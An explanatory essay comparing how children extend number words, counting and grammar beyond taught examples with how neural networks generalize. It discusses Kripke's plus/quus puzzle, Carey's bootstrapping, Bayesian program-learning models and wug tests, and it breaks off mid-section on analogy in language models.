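# How children extend concepts beyond taught examples, and what neural networks can learn from it

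## What it means to generalize beyond taught examples

Generalization means applying what was learned from particular cases to new ones. Psychologists study it in children, who learn a few numbers, words and procedures from the people around them and then apply some of these far more widely than anyone showed them. Computer scientists study it in neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal numbers until their outputs match a set of examples.

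Both fields have difficulty telling whether a learner has the general rule, because a learner without it may give the same answers within the training range, meaning the set of cases that teaching or training has covered. The difference shows outside that range, as when a child who can count to 20 is asked what comes after 105, or a network that has practised adding 5-digit numbers is given two 20-digit ones. Adding one works the same way at 105 as at 5, and column addition works the same way in the twentieth column as in the second, so a learner that has the rule needs no further lesson. A learner that has only the practised cases, or some other rule that happens to hold among them, will go wrong.

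### Kinds of extension

A learner can leave the training range in several directions, and success in one direction is weak evidence about the others.

| Extension | A child | A network |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or longer cases | Counting on from 105 after practice up to 20 | 20-digit sums after 5-digit ones |
| Harder cases | Subtraction with borrowing after subtraction without it | Competition problems after school exercises |
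| A new kind of element | Counting drum beats after counting only toys | A symbol that never occurred in training |
| A new setting or notation | Working out change in a shop after written sums | Word problems after bare equations |
| New combinations of known parts | Following "hop twice around the chair" when only the words are familiar | Two operations that training never put together |

Length generalization means applying a procedure learned on short inputs to longer ones. Easy-to-hard generalization means improving on hard problems after training only on easier ones of the same kind. It matters most where people can't check the answers to the hard problems. Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of known parts.

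Far transfer is the use of a skill in a setting or format that looks very different from the one in which the learner acquired it. It can fail even after long practice. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) notes that more than a century ago, Woodworth and Thorndike gave people long practice at judging the areas of rectangles and found no improvement with other shapes.

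These kinds of generalization can occur together. A child who knows the word "hundred" can answer "a hundred and six" by combining familiar words. But a child who has never heard "hundred" faces a new word as well as a larger number, so we could learn little from her silence about whether she understands that every number has a next one. Researchers also classify generalization differently. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on language-processing systems, sorted their tests into six types, and found no real agreement on which types matter.

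### How networks learn, and how researchers test them

A network begins with random internal numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind of training, a program feeds it an input, compares its output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The researcher then freezes the weights and scores the network on examples held back from training.

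Two network designs come up often, the recurrent network and the transformer. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a running summary, repeating the same operation however long the input is. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the symbols in parallel and computes how much each one should draw on the others. Parallel processing loses the order of the symbols, so a transformer also needs a position embedding, a signal for where each symbol stands in the sequence. If the training sequences never went past position 10, the network has not been trained on the signal for position 20.

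Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts its weights to favor those that earn higher rewards. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which lets it split a long calculation into short ones.

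These stages make it hard to tell what was absent from a model's training data. Someone who fine-tunes a language model on 5-digit sums controls only that stage, and the pretraining text may well contain longer sums. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask, for every experiment, at which stage the test data differ from the training data. Many researchers avoid the problem by training a small network from scratch on data they made themselves. Their results apply to such networks and don't establish a limit on what large models can do.

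### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means answering for a case that lies among the practised ones, while extrapolation means answering for one outside them. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes simple networks trained just to output the number they were given. They succeeded within the training range, but their error rose steeply above and below it, even though many of the designs could in principle have represented the correct function.

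The formal definition of interpolation has limited use. A case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that when each case consists of more than about 100 measurements, a new case almost never falls inside the hull. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, so by this standard every working image classifier extrapolates, and the term doesn't distinguish one classifier from another. It is more useful to say how the test cases go beyond the training cases. For number problems, *Can Neural Networks Do Arithmetic?* (Testolin, 2024) lists larger numbers, more numbers per problem, and more operations strung together.

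Generalization also depends on how the examples are encoded. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the example of the sine wave between −π and π. A ninth-degree polynomial stays within a hundredth of the wave over that interval, but at 2π the polynomial has risen to about 11.9 while the wave is back at 0. At any fixed precision, no amount of training between −π and π can determine which curve to continue. If the network instead receives each x as a point on a circle, (sin x, cos x), every later x lands on a point that training has already covered, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. This works because whoever chose the encoding assumed in advance that the curve repeats.

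The most common test in machine learning stays within the range of the training examples. The researcher shuffles all the examples, trains on most of them and tests on the rest, so the test cases are new but of the same kind. This can reveal that a learner has merely memorized its examples. It cannot show that the learner follows the intended rule, because every rule that holds within that range earns the same score, and it cannot show far transfer, because the setting never changes. Hupkes and colleagues point to GLUE, a suite of language tests on which scores rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in under a year, while other studies found that high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts that failed elsewhere. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training cases, so it can distinguish between some rules that fit the training examples equally well.

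Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show that learners can do equally well on familiar kinds of examples and still generalize differently. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string had as many closing brackets as opening ones and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string broke both rules. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings and another rejected most. A few judged them by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting, while with two or three layers the outcome could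 depend on the random starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that practical systems, including some in medical imaging, can also score equally on held-back data but behave differently in use.

Networks can do more than interpolate. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. These three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray removed all direct feedback on one of them. Guessing from the most similar patterns would give the wrong answer. For example, if the hidden pattern is 110, the answer is 0, but the three patterns that differ from it by one cell (010, 100 and 111) all have the answer 1.

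A two-layer transformer still recovered the missing answer in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns where it had failed at first. It learned the answer by predicting several steps ahead, because a wrong value for the hidden pattern causes errors in later values on which it received feedback. The data therefore contained the answer indirectly, and Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps are enough to determine it. Sums of 5-digit numbers contain no such indirect evidence of what should happen at 20 digits.

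### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave this problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the example. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. (For any real person some such number exists.) She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

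x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and that 68 and 57 do make 125, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she was adding all along. She might say that she learned a method: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, put them together and count them all. The sceptic then asks why "count" did not mean "quount", which agrees with counting in every case so far. Any rule she uses to support the previous one needs the same kind of support.

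Kripke's question concerns meaning, and his sceptic concludes that no fact determines what a person means by a word. The study of learning requires only the weaker claim that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of correct answers, and this is very hard to dispute. Something other than those answers must therefore incline the learner towards some rules over others. Machine learning researchers call this inductive bias, which *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines as the assumptions a learning algorithm makes to generalize beyond its training data.

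No bias is best for every kind of data. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the no-free-lunch theorems as showing that, without prior knowledge, all statistical learners generalize equally well on average across all possible data distributions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of an idealized universal method of prediction, draws the practical lesson that one should ask which kinds of data a given bias suits.

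A network's design is one source of bias. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) compares four models that learned to copy numbers. A plain one-layer network failed on the test numbers, while a model that applied the same small filter at every position could copy numbers of any length.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a preference for simple rules is a substantive assumption, and that the choice of language in which to state the rules is part of it. Such a preference seems to rule out quus, which needs an extra clause, but among people whose basic vocabulary included "quus", plus would be the function that needed one.

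### Replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers answer that the woman was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and the sceptic can place the exception among those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that the glass is also disposed to break in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be there unchanged, whereas a person adding those enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe and would no longer be the same finite creature.

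Errors pose a second difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always makes mistakes in carrying and answers 28 for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly computing some function other than addition, yet any teacher would say he is adding badly. An experimenter can measure the dispositions of a child or a network and use them to predict what the learner will do next, but not to judge whether the answer is right.

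Another answer appeals to bias. The philosopher David Lewis held that quaddition is a less natural way of going on than addition, and so less eligible to be what anyone means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people know what they mean by "plus" without first weighing hypotheses about their own past behaviour. This counts against bias as an account of meaning, but not as an explanation of why learners extend their examples one way rather than another. A finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, so something has to tip the learner towards one of them.

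Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that building a bias into a network may help it follow one rule without giving it a general ability to learn new ones. In their tests, such additions delayed the collapse in performance on longer sums but did not prevent it.

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact inside the speaker that determines what she means. People say that someone means plus when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct her when her answers differ. This explains how Smith's 28 can be a mistake. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are as finite as one person's, so a whole community might be following a quus-like rule without knowing it. The appeal to practice also doesn't explain how a learner arrives at the answer that counts as correct.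 Barman and colleagues add that a speaker remains open to correction by others, while a model under test is scored against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases.

### Two hazards in comparing children with models

Children and models bring very different amounts of experience to a task. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people can generalize from a few examples because they draw on a lifetime of regularities observed in the world. A five-year-old who learns a counting game in three turns has already spent years talking, playing with toys and using her fingers. Each transformer in the bracket experiment was trained on a million strings and had no other experience. A pretrained language model, however, can have more relevant experience than the child, since it has processed more text than anyone could read. Counting only the examples inside the experiment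 therefore favors the child over the bracket transformers, but can favor a pretrained model over the child.

The tests may also measure different things. Dekker and colleagues compared networks with adults on a task of matching coloured shapes to places on a screen. They analysed generalization only in the people who had met a standard during training, 235 of 304 in the first experiment. This is a sensible way to study how people use what they have learned, but the result does not describe everyone who tried the task. A child may also fail because she is tired or has misunderstood the question, and a network may fail because the format is unfamiliar.

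Correct answers can also overstate how well a learner follows a procedure. When Barman and colleagues gave a language model an explicit procedure for adding 5-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right, but it carried out every step correctly in only 24 of those 90.

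## The view that children infer a general rule

According to the most ambitious account, children get past their examples by working out a rule that covers every case, including cases nobody has shown them. The best evidence for this comes from counting. A child memorizes a count list ("one, two, three" and so on) and hears adults use the first few words for small groups of things. From this she works out the cardinal principle, which is that the last word said in a correct count gives the number of things in the set. In stronger versions of the view, she also works out the successor function, the rule that every natural number n has a next one, n + 1. Her examples alone would fit other rules just as well, as sums of numbers below 57 fit both plus and quus.

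### The Give-a-Number task

Most of the evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Karen Wynn refined in the early 1990s. An experimenter puts ten or fifteen toys in front of a child and asks, for example, "Can you give me four?" In the usual version, the next request goes up by one after a success and down by one after a failure, and the child gets credit for a number if she gives that many toys correctly two times out of three. The task is harder than answering "How many?", because a child can answer that question by repeating the last word of her count without knowing what it means.

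The psychologist Susan Carey reports in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004) that young two-year-olds can typically already recite the list of number words while touching objects one by one. They hand over one penny when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for two, three or five, and the handful is no bigger for "five" than for "two". When shown cards with up to eight fish, they say "one fish" for the single fish and "two fishies" for all the rest. Researchers call these children one-knowers. After six to nine months they become two-knowers, who can give one or two things but grab a handful for any larger number, and some months after that they become three-knowers.

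In Wynn's data, the pattern changes at about three and a half. Children who could give four things could also give five, and they seemed to understand how counting works for every number they could count to. They also corrected their mistakes differently. When the experimenter asked them to count and fix a wrong number, they took things away if there were too many and added things if there were too few. One-, two- and three-knowers almost always added more, even if they had just counted to six when asked for four.

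Defenders of the rule view emphasize that the slow learning of number words stops. If children learned each number word by hearing it alongside sets of the right size, "five" should take longer than "four", and "six" longer still, because adults say the larger numbers less often. Carey notes that children pass through similar stages in every culture where researchers have looked, including Russia, China and Japan.

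However, the change may be less sudden than it looks. Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025), in *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, reviewed 210 articles covering more than 15,000 children and found that researchers often ask for no more than six things, because they assume that a child who can give six can give ten. Most studies require success up to five or six before they credit a child with understanding counting, but a few require only four. When researchers do ask for larger numbers, some children can give five things but fail at six or seven. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* adds that children often have partial knowledge of the next number above their level. These findings count against a single leap right after "three", but they are compatible with a child learning a few more number words separately and inferring the rule later.

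### Carey's bootstrapping account

Carey's explanation starts from what infants can do before they know any number words. They have a rough sense of magnitude that depends on ratios, so seven-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. They can also keep track of a few individual objects. If an infant of about a year sees three things go into a box, she reaches in until she has taken out three. But if four go in and she gets one back, she doesn't keep searching for the others.

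Neither ability amounts to knowing the whole numbers. The sense of magnitude can't distinguish 24 from 25, so it can't represent "exactly one more". Object tracking is exact but stops at three, and it has a symbol for each object but none for a number. Carey's account therefore needs a process that produces something more powerful than anything it started with. She calls this process bootstrapping, and it has four steps.

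1. The child memorizes the count list as a string of sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". The words serve as placeholders. She knows that "five" comes after "four", but not how many things it refers to.
2. She learns "one" much as she learns the word "a", and "two" much as children learning certain other languages learn a special word ending for pairs. Each word gets its meaning from a mental model of a small set: one object, two objects, and later three.
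3. She notices a parallel between two kinds of order. When she moves one word along the list, from "one" to "two" or from "two" to "three", the set gains one object. Carey calls this a "wild analogy", because the order of words in a chant and the order of sets by size are very different things.
4. She generalizes. If a number word refers to a set of n things, the next word in the list refers to a set of n + 1.

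The child can now understand "five" as one more than four, although she has no mental model of five separate objects. The account also explains why the slow stages end at about three, which is the limit of object tracking. Carey leaves the sense of magnitude out of the process because children don't learn which rough magnitudes go with the words above "five" until about six months after they understand counting.

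Some evidence from other languages supports the second step. Chinese and Japanese don't distinguish singular from plural. Children in China and Japan learn the count list as early as English-speaking children do, but they become one-knowers several months later.

The fourth step has drawn the most criticism. Lance Rips and colleagues objected that a child who knows "one", "two" and "three" could just as well infer that the numbers start over after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. Children do sometimes think this way. One told an interviewer that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. Rips and colleagues argued that a child who rejects all such circular systems must already have something with the structure of the natural numbers, so bootstrapping hasn't explained where that structure came from.

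In *Young Natural-Number Arithmeticians*, Gelman argues that children have nonverbal counting principles from the start, before they learn the number words: give each item one tag, keep the tags in a fixed order, and let the last tag stand for the number. Learning to count then means finding out which words serve as the tags. In one of her studies, a two-and-a-half-year-old counted three toy mice as "one, two, six", and did so again later. The child seems to have applied the right principles with a wrong word. In another study, three-year-olds predicted how many things would remain after a small addition or subtraction, then counted to check. Their predictions were in the right direction 80% of the time, and their checks were correct 92% of the time.

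Carey answers that these tasks mostly involve sets small enough for object tracking. Gelman also reports sensible predictions for answers up to 15, but the 14 children who made them were roughly four and five. Many children already pass Give-a-Number at that age, so the results can't show that the principles come before the words.

### Counting as a short program

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) addressed Rips's challenge in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* with a computer model that can represent circular number systems but still learns the ordinary one. Each hypothesis in the model is a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The programs combine operations a two-year-old plausibly has, such as checking whether a set contains exactly one, two or three things, removing one thing, and moving to the next word in the count list. A program can also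 run itself on a smaller set, which is called recursion.

Put into ordinary English, the program of a three-knower is a list of separate definitions:

If the set has one thing, answer "one". If it has two, answer "two". If it has three, answer "three". Otherwise give no answer.

The program of a child who understands counting is recursive:

If the set has one thing, answer "one". Otherwise remove one thing, run this program on the rest, and answer with the next word in the list.

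Given three toys, the recursive program removes one and runs on the remaining two, then removes another and runs on the remaining one. That last run returns "one", so the run on two toys returns "two", and the run on three returns "three". The same few lines work for a set of any size, as long as the count list has enough words.

The model weighs the programs with Bayes' rule:

P(L | D) = P(D | L) × P(L) / P(D)

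Here L is a program, and D is the data, which consists of the number words a child has heard and the sets they described. P(L) is the prior, the probability of the program before any data. It is higher for short programs and programs that reuse their parts, and lower for programs with recursion, because a recursive program must track unfinished steps. P(D | L) is the likelihood, which measures how well the program predicts the words. P(D) is the same for every program, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

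To calculate the likelihood, the model assumes that with probability α the child hears the correct word for the set, and otherwise hears a word drawn at random from a list of N words. Each word then contributes one of three values:

- α + (1 − α)/N if the program returns the word that the child heard
- 1/N if the program gives no answer
- (1 − α)/N if the program returns a different word

A program that gives no answer therefore scores better than one that gives a wrong answer, so the model, like the children, leaves the larger number words without an exact meaning until it has evidence for one.

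A worked example with an invented prior shows how the recursive program overtakes the separate definitions. Let N be 10 and α be 0.75, and suppose that the three-knower program is initially a million times as probable as the recursive one. Words for one, two or three things don't change the odds, because both programs predict them equally well. But each time the child hears the correct word for a larger set, that word has a probability of 0.775 under the recursive program and 0.1 under the three-knower program, so the odds shift towards the recursive program by a factor of 7.75.

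| Correct words heard for sets of four or more | Odds, recursive to three-knower | Probability of the recursive program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1 to 2,148 | 0.05% |
| 6 | 1 to 4.6 | 18% |
| 7 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 8 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 9 | 101 to 1 | 99% |

If one number word in ten describes a set of four or more, a learner hears the seventh such word after about 70 number words. The evidence builds up steadily, but the learner's preferred program changes within a few words, and that change gives every larger number its meaning at once.

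Piantadosi and colleagues ran the full model on data that matched how often each number word occurs in speech to children aged 20 to 40 months. As the number of examples grew, the most probable program changed from that of a one-knower to that of a two-knower, then a three-knower, and finally to a recursive program. After 200 examples, the leading recursive program was about 60,000 times as probable as a program with three separate definitions.

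Circular systems score worse in this model for two reasons. They give wrong answers for sets past the point where they restart, and they need an extra test to decide when to restart, which makes them longer. The second reason applies even if the restart lies beyond any number the child has heard. When the researchers changed the data so that the words started over after "five", the model learned the circular system instead, so the ordinary numbers are not built in. The bias towards them still depends on which operations count as basic, just as the preference for plus over quus depends on the vocabulary. Piantadosi and colleagues say that if young children found circular counting as easy as handling small sets, the model would need another basic operation and its predictions would change substantially.

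The model explains the order of the stages better than their timing. How long the three-knower stage lasts depends on how large a penalty for recursion the researchers chose. Without the penalty, the model adopts the recursive program soon after it has learned "one". With a very large penalty, it remains a four-knower for a long time.

The model also differs from Carey's account on a point that experiments can test. In the model, the leap happens because separate definitions fail to explain the words for larger sets, so a child who heard only "one", "two" and "three" would never make it. In Carey's account, those three words could be enough to suggest the analogy. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, cite an intervention study in which extra counting practice with small numbers led children to make the leap earlier, which favors Carey's account.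 Their new model makes the leap by finding the parallel between "next word" and "one more". It is an early prototype that chooses among only 75 number systems, including the stages that researchers had already observed in children.

### The grammar of number words

A recursive program for counting cannot count past the end of the child's count list. If a child can recite only as far as "ten", the program has no word to return for eleven toys. Piantadosi and colleagues leave open how children learn that there is always another word.

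In *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?*, Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues examine the idea that children get the missing rule from the grammar of number words. In English, the words "one" to "nine" come after "twenty", and again after "thirty" and "forty". A child who notices this pattern of decade plus unit can produce number words she has never heard. She may also notice that "sixty" and "seventy" are built from "six" and "seven". She could then come to believe that numbers never end because the rule lets her keep making number words.

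Children's mistakes suggest that they use such a rule. When they count as high as they can, they often get stuck at 29 or 39, where they need the name of the next decade. If they had memorized the list like the alphabet, they should be just as likely to stop at 22 or 25. Some languages make the pattern easier to find than others. In Cantonese, 25 is literally "two-ten-five", and the words are regular up to 99. In Hindi, two is *do* and five is *pānch*, but 25 is *pachchīs*, which a child could hardly work out from its parts.

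If this account is right, children learn the general rule in two parts, at different ages. They usually pass Give-a-Number by about four, yet many who pass can't say how many things are in a box after someone adds one. American children are around five and a half when they first say that numbers never end. Children would therefore learn cardinality first, and the successor function only after they have learned to generate the count list.

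A child can learn from grammar that "thirty-one" comes after "thirty", but not that thirty-one things are one more than thirty things, so she still needs the link between words and sets that Carey describes. Some children also seem to believe in numbers that they have no words for. In a study Gelman describes, children between five and eight were more willing to say that adding one could go on forever than that counting could. One explained that there were no real numbers that high, "but you could make them up."

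### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody could learn a new concept in the way this view requires. On his account, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it against experience. But a learner can only form hypotheses that her existing concepts can express. If she can already express "exactly one more than four", she isn't acquiring a new concept when she connects it with "five". Otherwise, she can't consider the hypothesis at all, however much evidence she sees. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), which reports tests of whether small language models could extend their arithmetic to zero, describes this as the problem of getting from one universe of concepts to a more powerful one.

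Fodor concluded that the concept of a carburetor must be innate. It doesn't seem to be a combination of simpler concepts, so on his argument people can't have learned it. Carey (2014) calls this position "Mad Dog Nativism".

Carey denies that every new concept has to begin as a hypothesis stated in old ones. A child can learn the word "five" and its place in the list before she can think about exactly five things. She reasons with the word first and learns its meaning later, through the analogy with small sets. The philosopher Georges Rey replied that this may only show how a child comes to use a concept she already had. He added that Carey hadn't dealt with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which, like quus, concerns the many rules that fit the same evidence.

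Piantadosi and colleagues accept more of Fodor's argument. In their model, the basic operations never change, but the learner combines them in new ways. The recursive program was always possible, but the learner didn't use it at earlier stages. A few basic operations can express anything a computer can compute. If the mind works by computation, that includes the concept of a carburetor, so a child could learn the concept without being born with it.

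Das and colleagues think this concedes too much, since the model starts with every operation it will need. In their own model, the structure of the count list prompts the learner to invent a new kind of symbol for number. Yet they assume a general capacity for inventing such symbols, and Fodor could say that this capacity already contained the number system. His objection then concerns what a learner could express in principle. It doesn't explain why children who can recite the count list take another year and a half to understand it, or why they settle on the ordinary numbers when they do.

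## The view that well-structured examples are enough

A learner may generalize far beyond its examples without working out a general rule. If the examples share many partial regularities, learning which things tend to go together may be enough, because almost every new case will contain several familiar parts. Psychologists call this associative learning, and ordinary neural networks are the standard model of it. On this view, a child never has to form a hypothesis about the whole number system, so Fodor's question about where such hypotheses come from becomes less pressing.

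In *Learning the generative principles of a symbol system from limited examples*, Yuan, Xiang and colleagues tested whether well-structured examples are enough for learning the link between spoken number names and written numbers. Some preschoolers who hear "eight hundred and thirty-six" can pick out 836 from 834 or 863, although they have almost certainly never met that number. Many educators, however, think that children should not meet multi-digit numbers until first or second grade, when a teacher can explain the base-10 system.

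### The cues in 535

A child who hears "five hundred thirty-five" and sees 535 could learn several small associations from it. Each of them fails somewhere.

| Part of the name | What it suggests about the written number | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "five", said twice | There are two 5s | 55 also has two, but its name has only one "five" |
| The order of the words | What comes first in the name is on the left | In "sixteen" the six comes first, but the 6 is on the right |
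| "hundred" | There are three digits | "Two thousand five hundred twenty" has four |
| "thirty" | There is a 3, just before the last digit | "Twenty" sounds less like "two", and "eleven" gives no clue at all |

The cues overlap, so a child can often do without some of them. She can tell 535 from 53 just by knowing that "hundred" goes with longer numbers, and 535 from 538 just by the last word. 306 and 360 are harder to tell apart because they have the same digits, so she has to know where each digit goes and that nobody pronounces the zero.

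### Two studies with preschoolers

Yuan and colleagues worked with 148 children, whose average age was about four and a half. Those in the main groups had 54 short trials over three days, in which nobody explained tens and hundreds. In the first study, the trials covered 36 different numbers of one to four digits, and 24 of these came up only once. Some trials used a storybook about a boy who wanted to buy things, and the experimenter read out each price while pointing to its digits. In others, the experimenter built a number such as 235 from cards, saying "I need a 2 for two hundred", and the child copied it.

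Before and after the training, the children answered 16 questions. In each one, they heard a number's name and chose between two written numbers, such as 206 and 260. At least one number in every pair had not appeared in the training. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Group | Children | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: names together with written numbers | 40 | 61% | 69% |
| Study 1: the same activities with words and letters | 17 | 60% | 59% |
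| Study 2: names together with written numbers | 66 | 58% | 65% |
| Study 2: only the names, or only the written numbers | 25 | 55% | 58% |

Only the children who encountered names and written numbers together improved reliably. They also improved on pairs in which both numbers were new, from 54% to 63% in the first study and from 53% to 64% in the second. The second study used a fresh set of numbers, left out children who had scored above 85% at the start, and gave each child either the storybook or the cards, which worked about equally well.

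These gains are small, since seven or eight percentage points on 16 questions is about one more correct answer per child. The children with the lowest first scores improved most, but some of that would happen without any learning, because a very low score is partly bad luck. "I need a 2 for two hundred" also comes close to teaching one of the associations outright. No test number was longer than the longest training numbers, so the children were generalizing only within the training range. Yuan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that someone who had mastered the patterns up to 9,999 might need only one example, such as 21,578, to name every number up to 99,999.

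### The same task for a network

Improvement after so few examples doesn't show how the children did it. To test whether associations could be enough, Yuan and colleagues used a neural network designed to caption photographs. It turns a picture into a set of visual features, then produces words one at a time, giving some parts of the picture more weight than others for each word. After training it on everyday photographs, the researchers showed it a set of 64 written numbers with their names 100 times, far more practice than the children had.

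The researchers compared 50 trained networks with 50 untrained ones on 48 pairs of numbers. One measure used the probability that a network gave to the correct words. On this measure, the trained networks chose the right number 82% of the time and the untrained ones 49%. When both numbers were new, the scores were 83% and 49%. A second measure compared the spelling of the network's answer with the correct name. The trained networks scored 82% on it, but the untrained ones scored 69%, so it is weaker evidence of learning.

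The trained networks relied slightly more on the left of the picture for the first word of a name (56%) and clearly more on the right for the last word (72%). Like the children, they did best with single digits and worst with pairs like 306 and 360. This shared pattern fits the idea that both relied on overlapping cues, but a child who had a rule and was unsure about zeros would also have trouble with 306 and 360. The networks show that associations can produce this kind of generalization, though Yuan and colleagues don't claim that children learn the same way.

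Yuan and colleagues distinguish between behaving in line with a principle and representing it, which matters for every test of generalization. In 346, the principle is that the 3 stands for three hundreds and the 4 for four tens. A child can match the name to the number without knowing this, and some children still struggle with it in fifth grade, long after they can read such numbers aloud. Children eventually need the principle to calculate. Yuan and colleagues think the early associations might help a child look at the right digit while a teacher explains place value. Another possibility is that the associations around "hundred" and "-ty" already contain a rough idea of places, which later lessons make explicit.

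### Wugs, "goed" and daxes

The dispute over rules and associations is older and fiercer in the study of language. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children between about four and seven a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Most said "wugs", which they could not have memorized because Berko had made the word up. But most failed with words like "gutch", which needs the longer ending "-es", even though they could say "glasses".

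On the rule view, the children had learned to add a plural ending to any noun, and the noun's last sound determines which form the ending takes. On the associative view, they extended the plurals they knew to "wug" because it resembles "bug", "rug" and "mug". Their difficulty with "gutch" somewhat favors the associative view, since a child who knew the full rule should be able to pluralize both words. But the children may have learned only part of the rule.

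Children also say "goed" and "bringed", often after months of saying "went" and "brought". They are unlikely to have copied these from adults. According to the rule view, children learn the rule "add -ed" and apply it whenever they fail to recall "went" in time. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered an alternative, a network that learned to turn verbs into their past tenses using one set of connections for regular and irregular verbs alike. It went through a stage of making similar errors because adjusting the shared connections to fit the many regular verbs also made it add "-ed" to irregular ones. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the errors began just when the researchers had enlarged the training set from 10 verbs to 420, most of them regular, and that children's vocabularies don't grow so abruptly.

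Errors like "goed" are well known but rare, making up a few percent of children's irregular past tenses. The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman concluded in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998) that children don't make rules as readily as people had supposed. The rule view can also explain why the errors are rare, because a child who remembers "went" well should use it instead of applying the rule.

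The third case concerns what a new noun refers to. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an odd-looking object, called it "a dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even when they differed in size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It usually helps children, because many of their first nouns, such as "cup" and "spoon", each name objects of similar shape.

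The associative explanation is that a child who has learned many nouns for objects grouped by shape comes to look at shape whenever she hears a new noun. A 2002 training study by Smith and colleagues supports this. Over several weeks, they taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up categories, each with its own shape. The toddlers then extended other new names by shape, which children of that age don't normally do. The rule view describes what the child has learned as an overhypothesis, a general belief about what categories are like. From a few nouns, she infers that each kind of object has its own shape, and she can then infer from a single example of a new kind what the others will look like. Four categories would be enough under either explanation, so the study shows that the shape bias can come from examples, but not what form the knowledge takes.

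*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) found that models trained on sequences of symbols could recall the features of training nouns but did not form a general expectation about new nouns. This is evidence against one associative route to the shape bias. But the models received symbols for shapes, while toddlers see and handle the objects.

### Analogy or rule in language models

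Language models have taken many versions of the wug test. Their success with regular patterns doesn't show whether they use rules or analogies, because both usually give the same answer. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) therefore studied a pattern with a lot of variation. English turns some adjectives into nouns with "-ity" and others with "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness", as in "selfishness", but those ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

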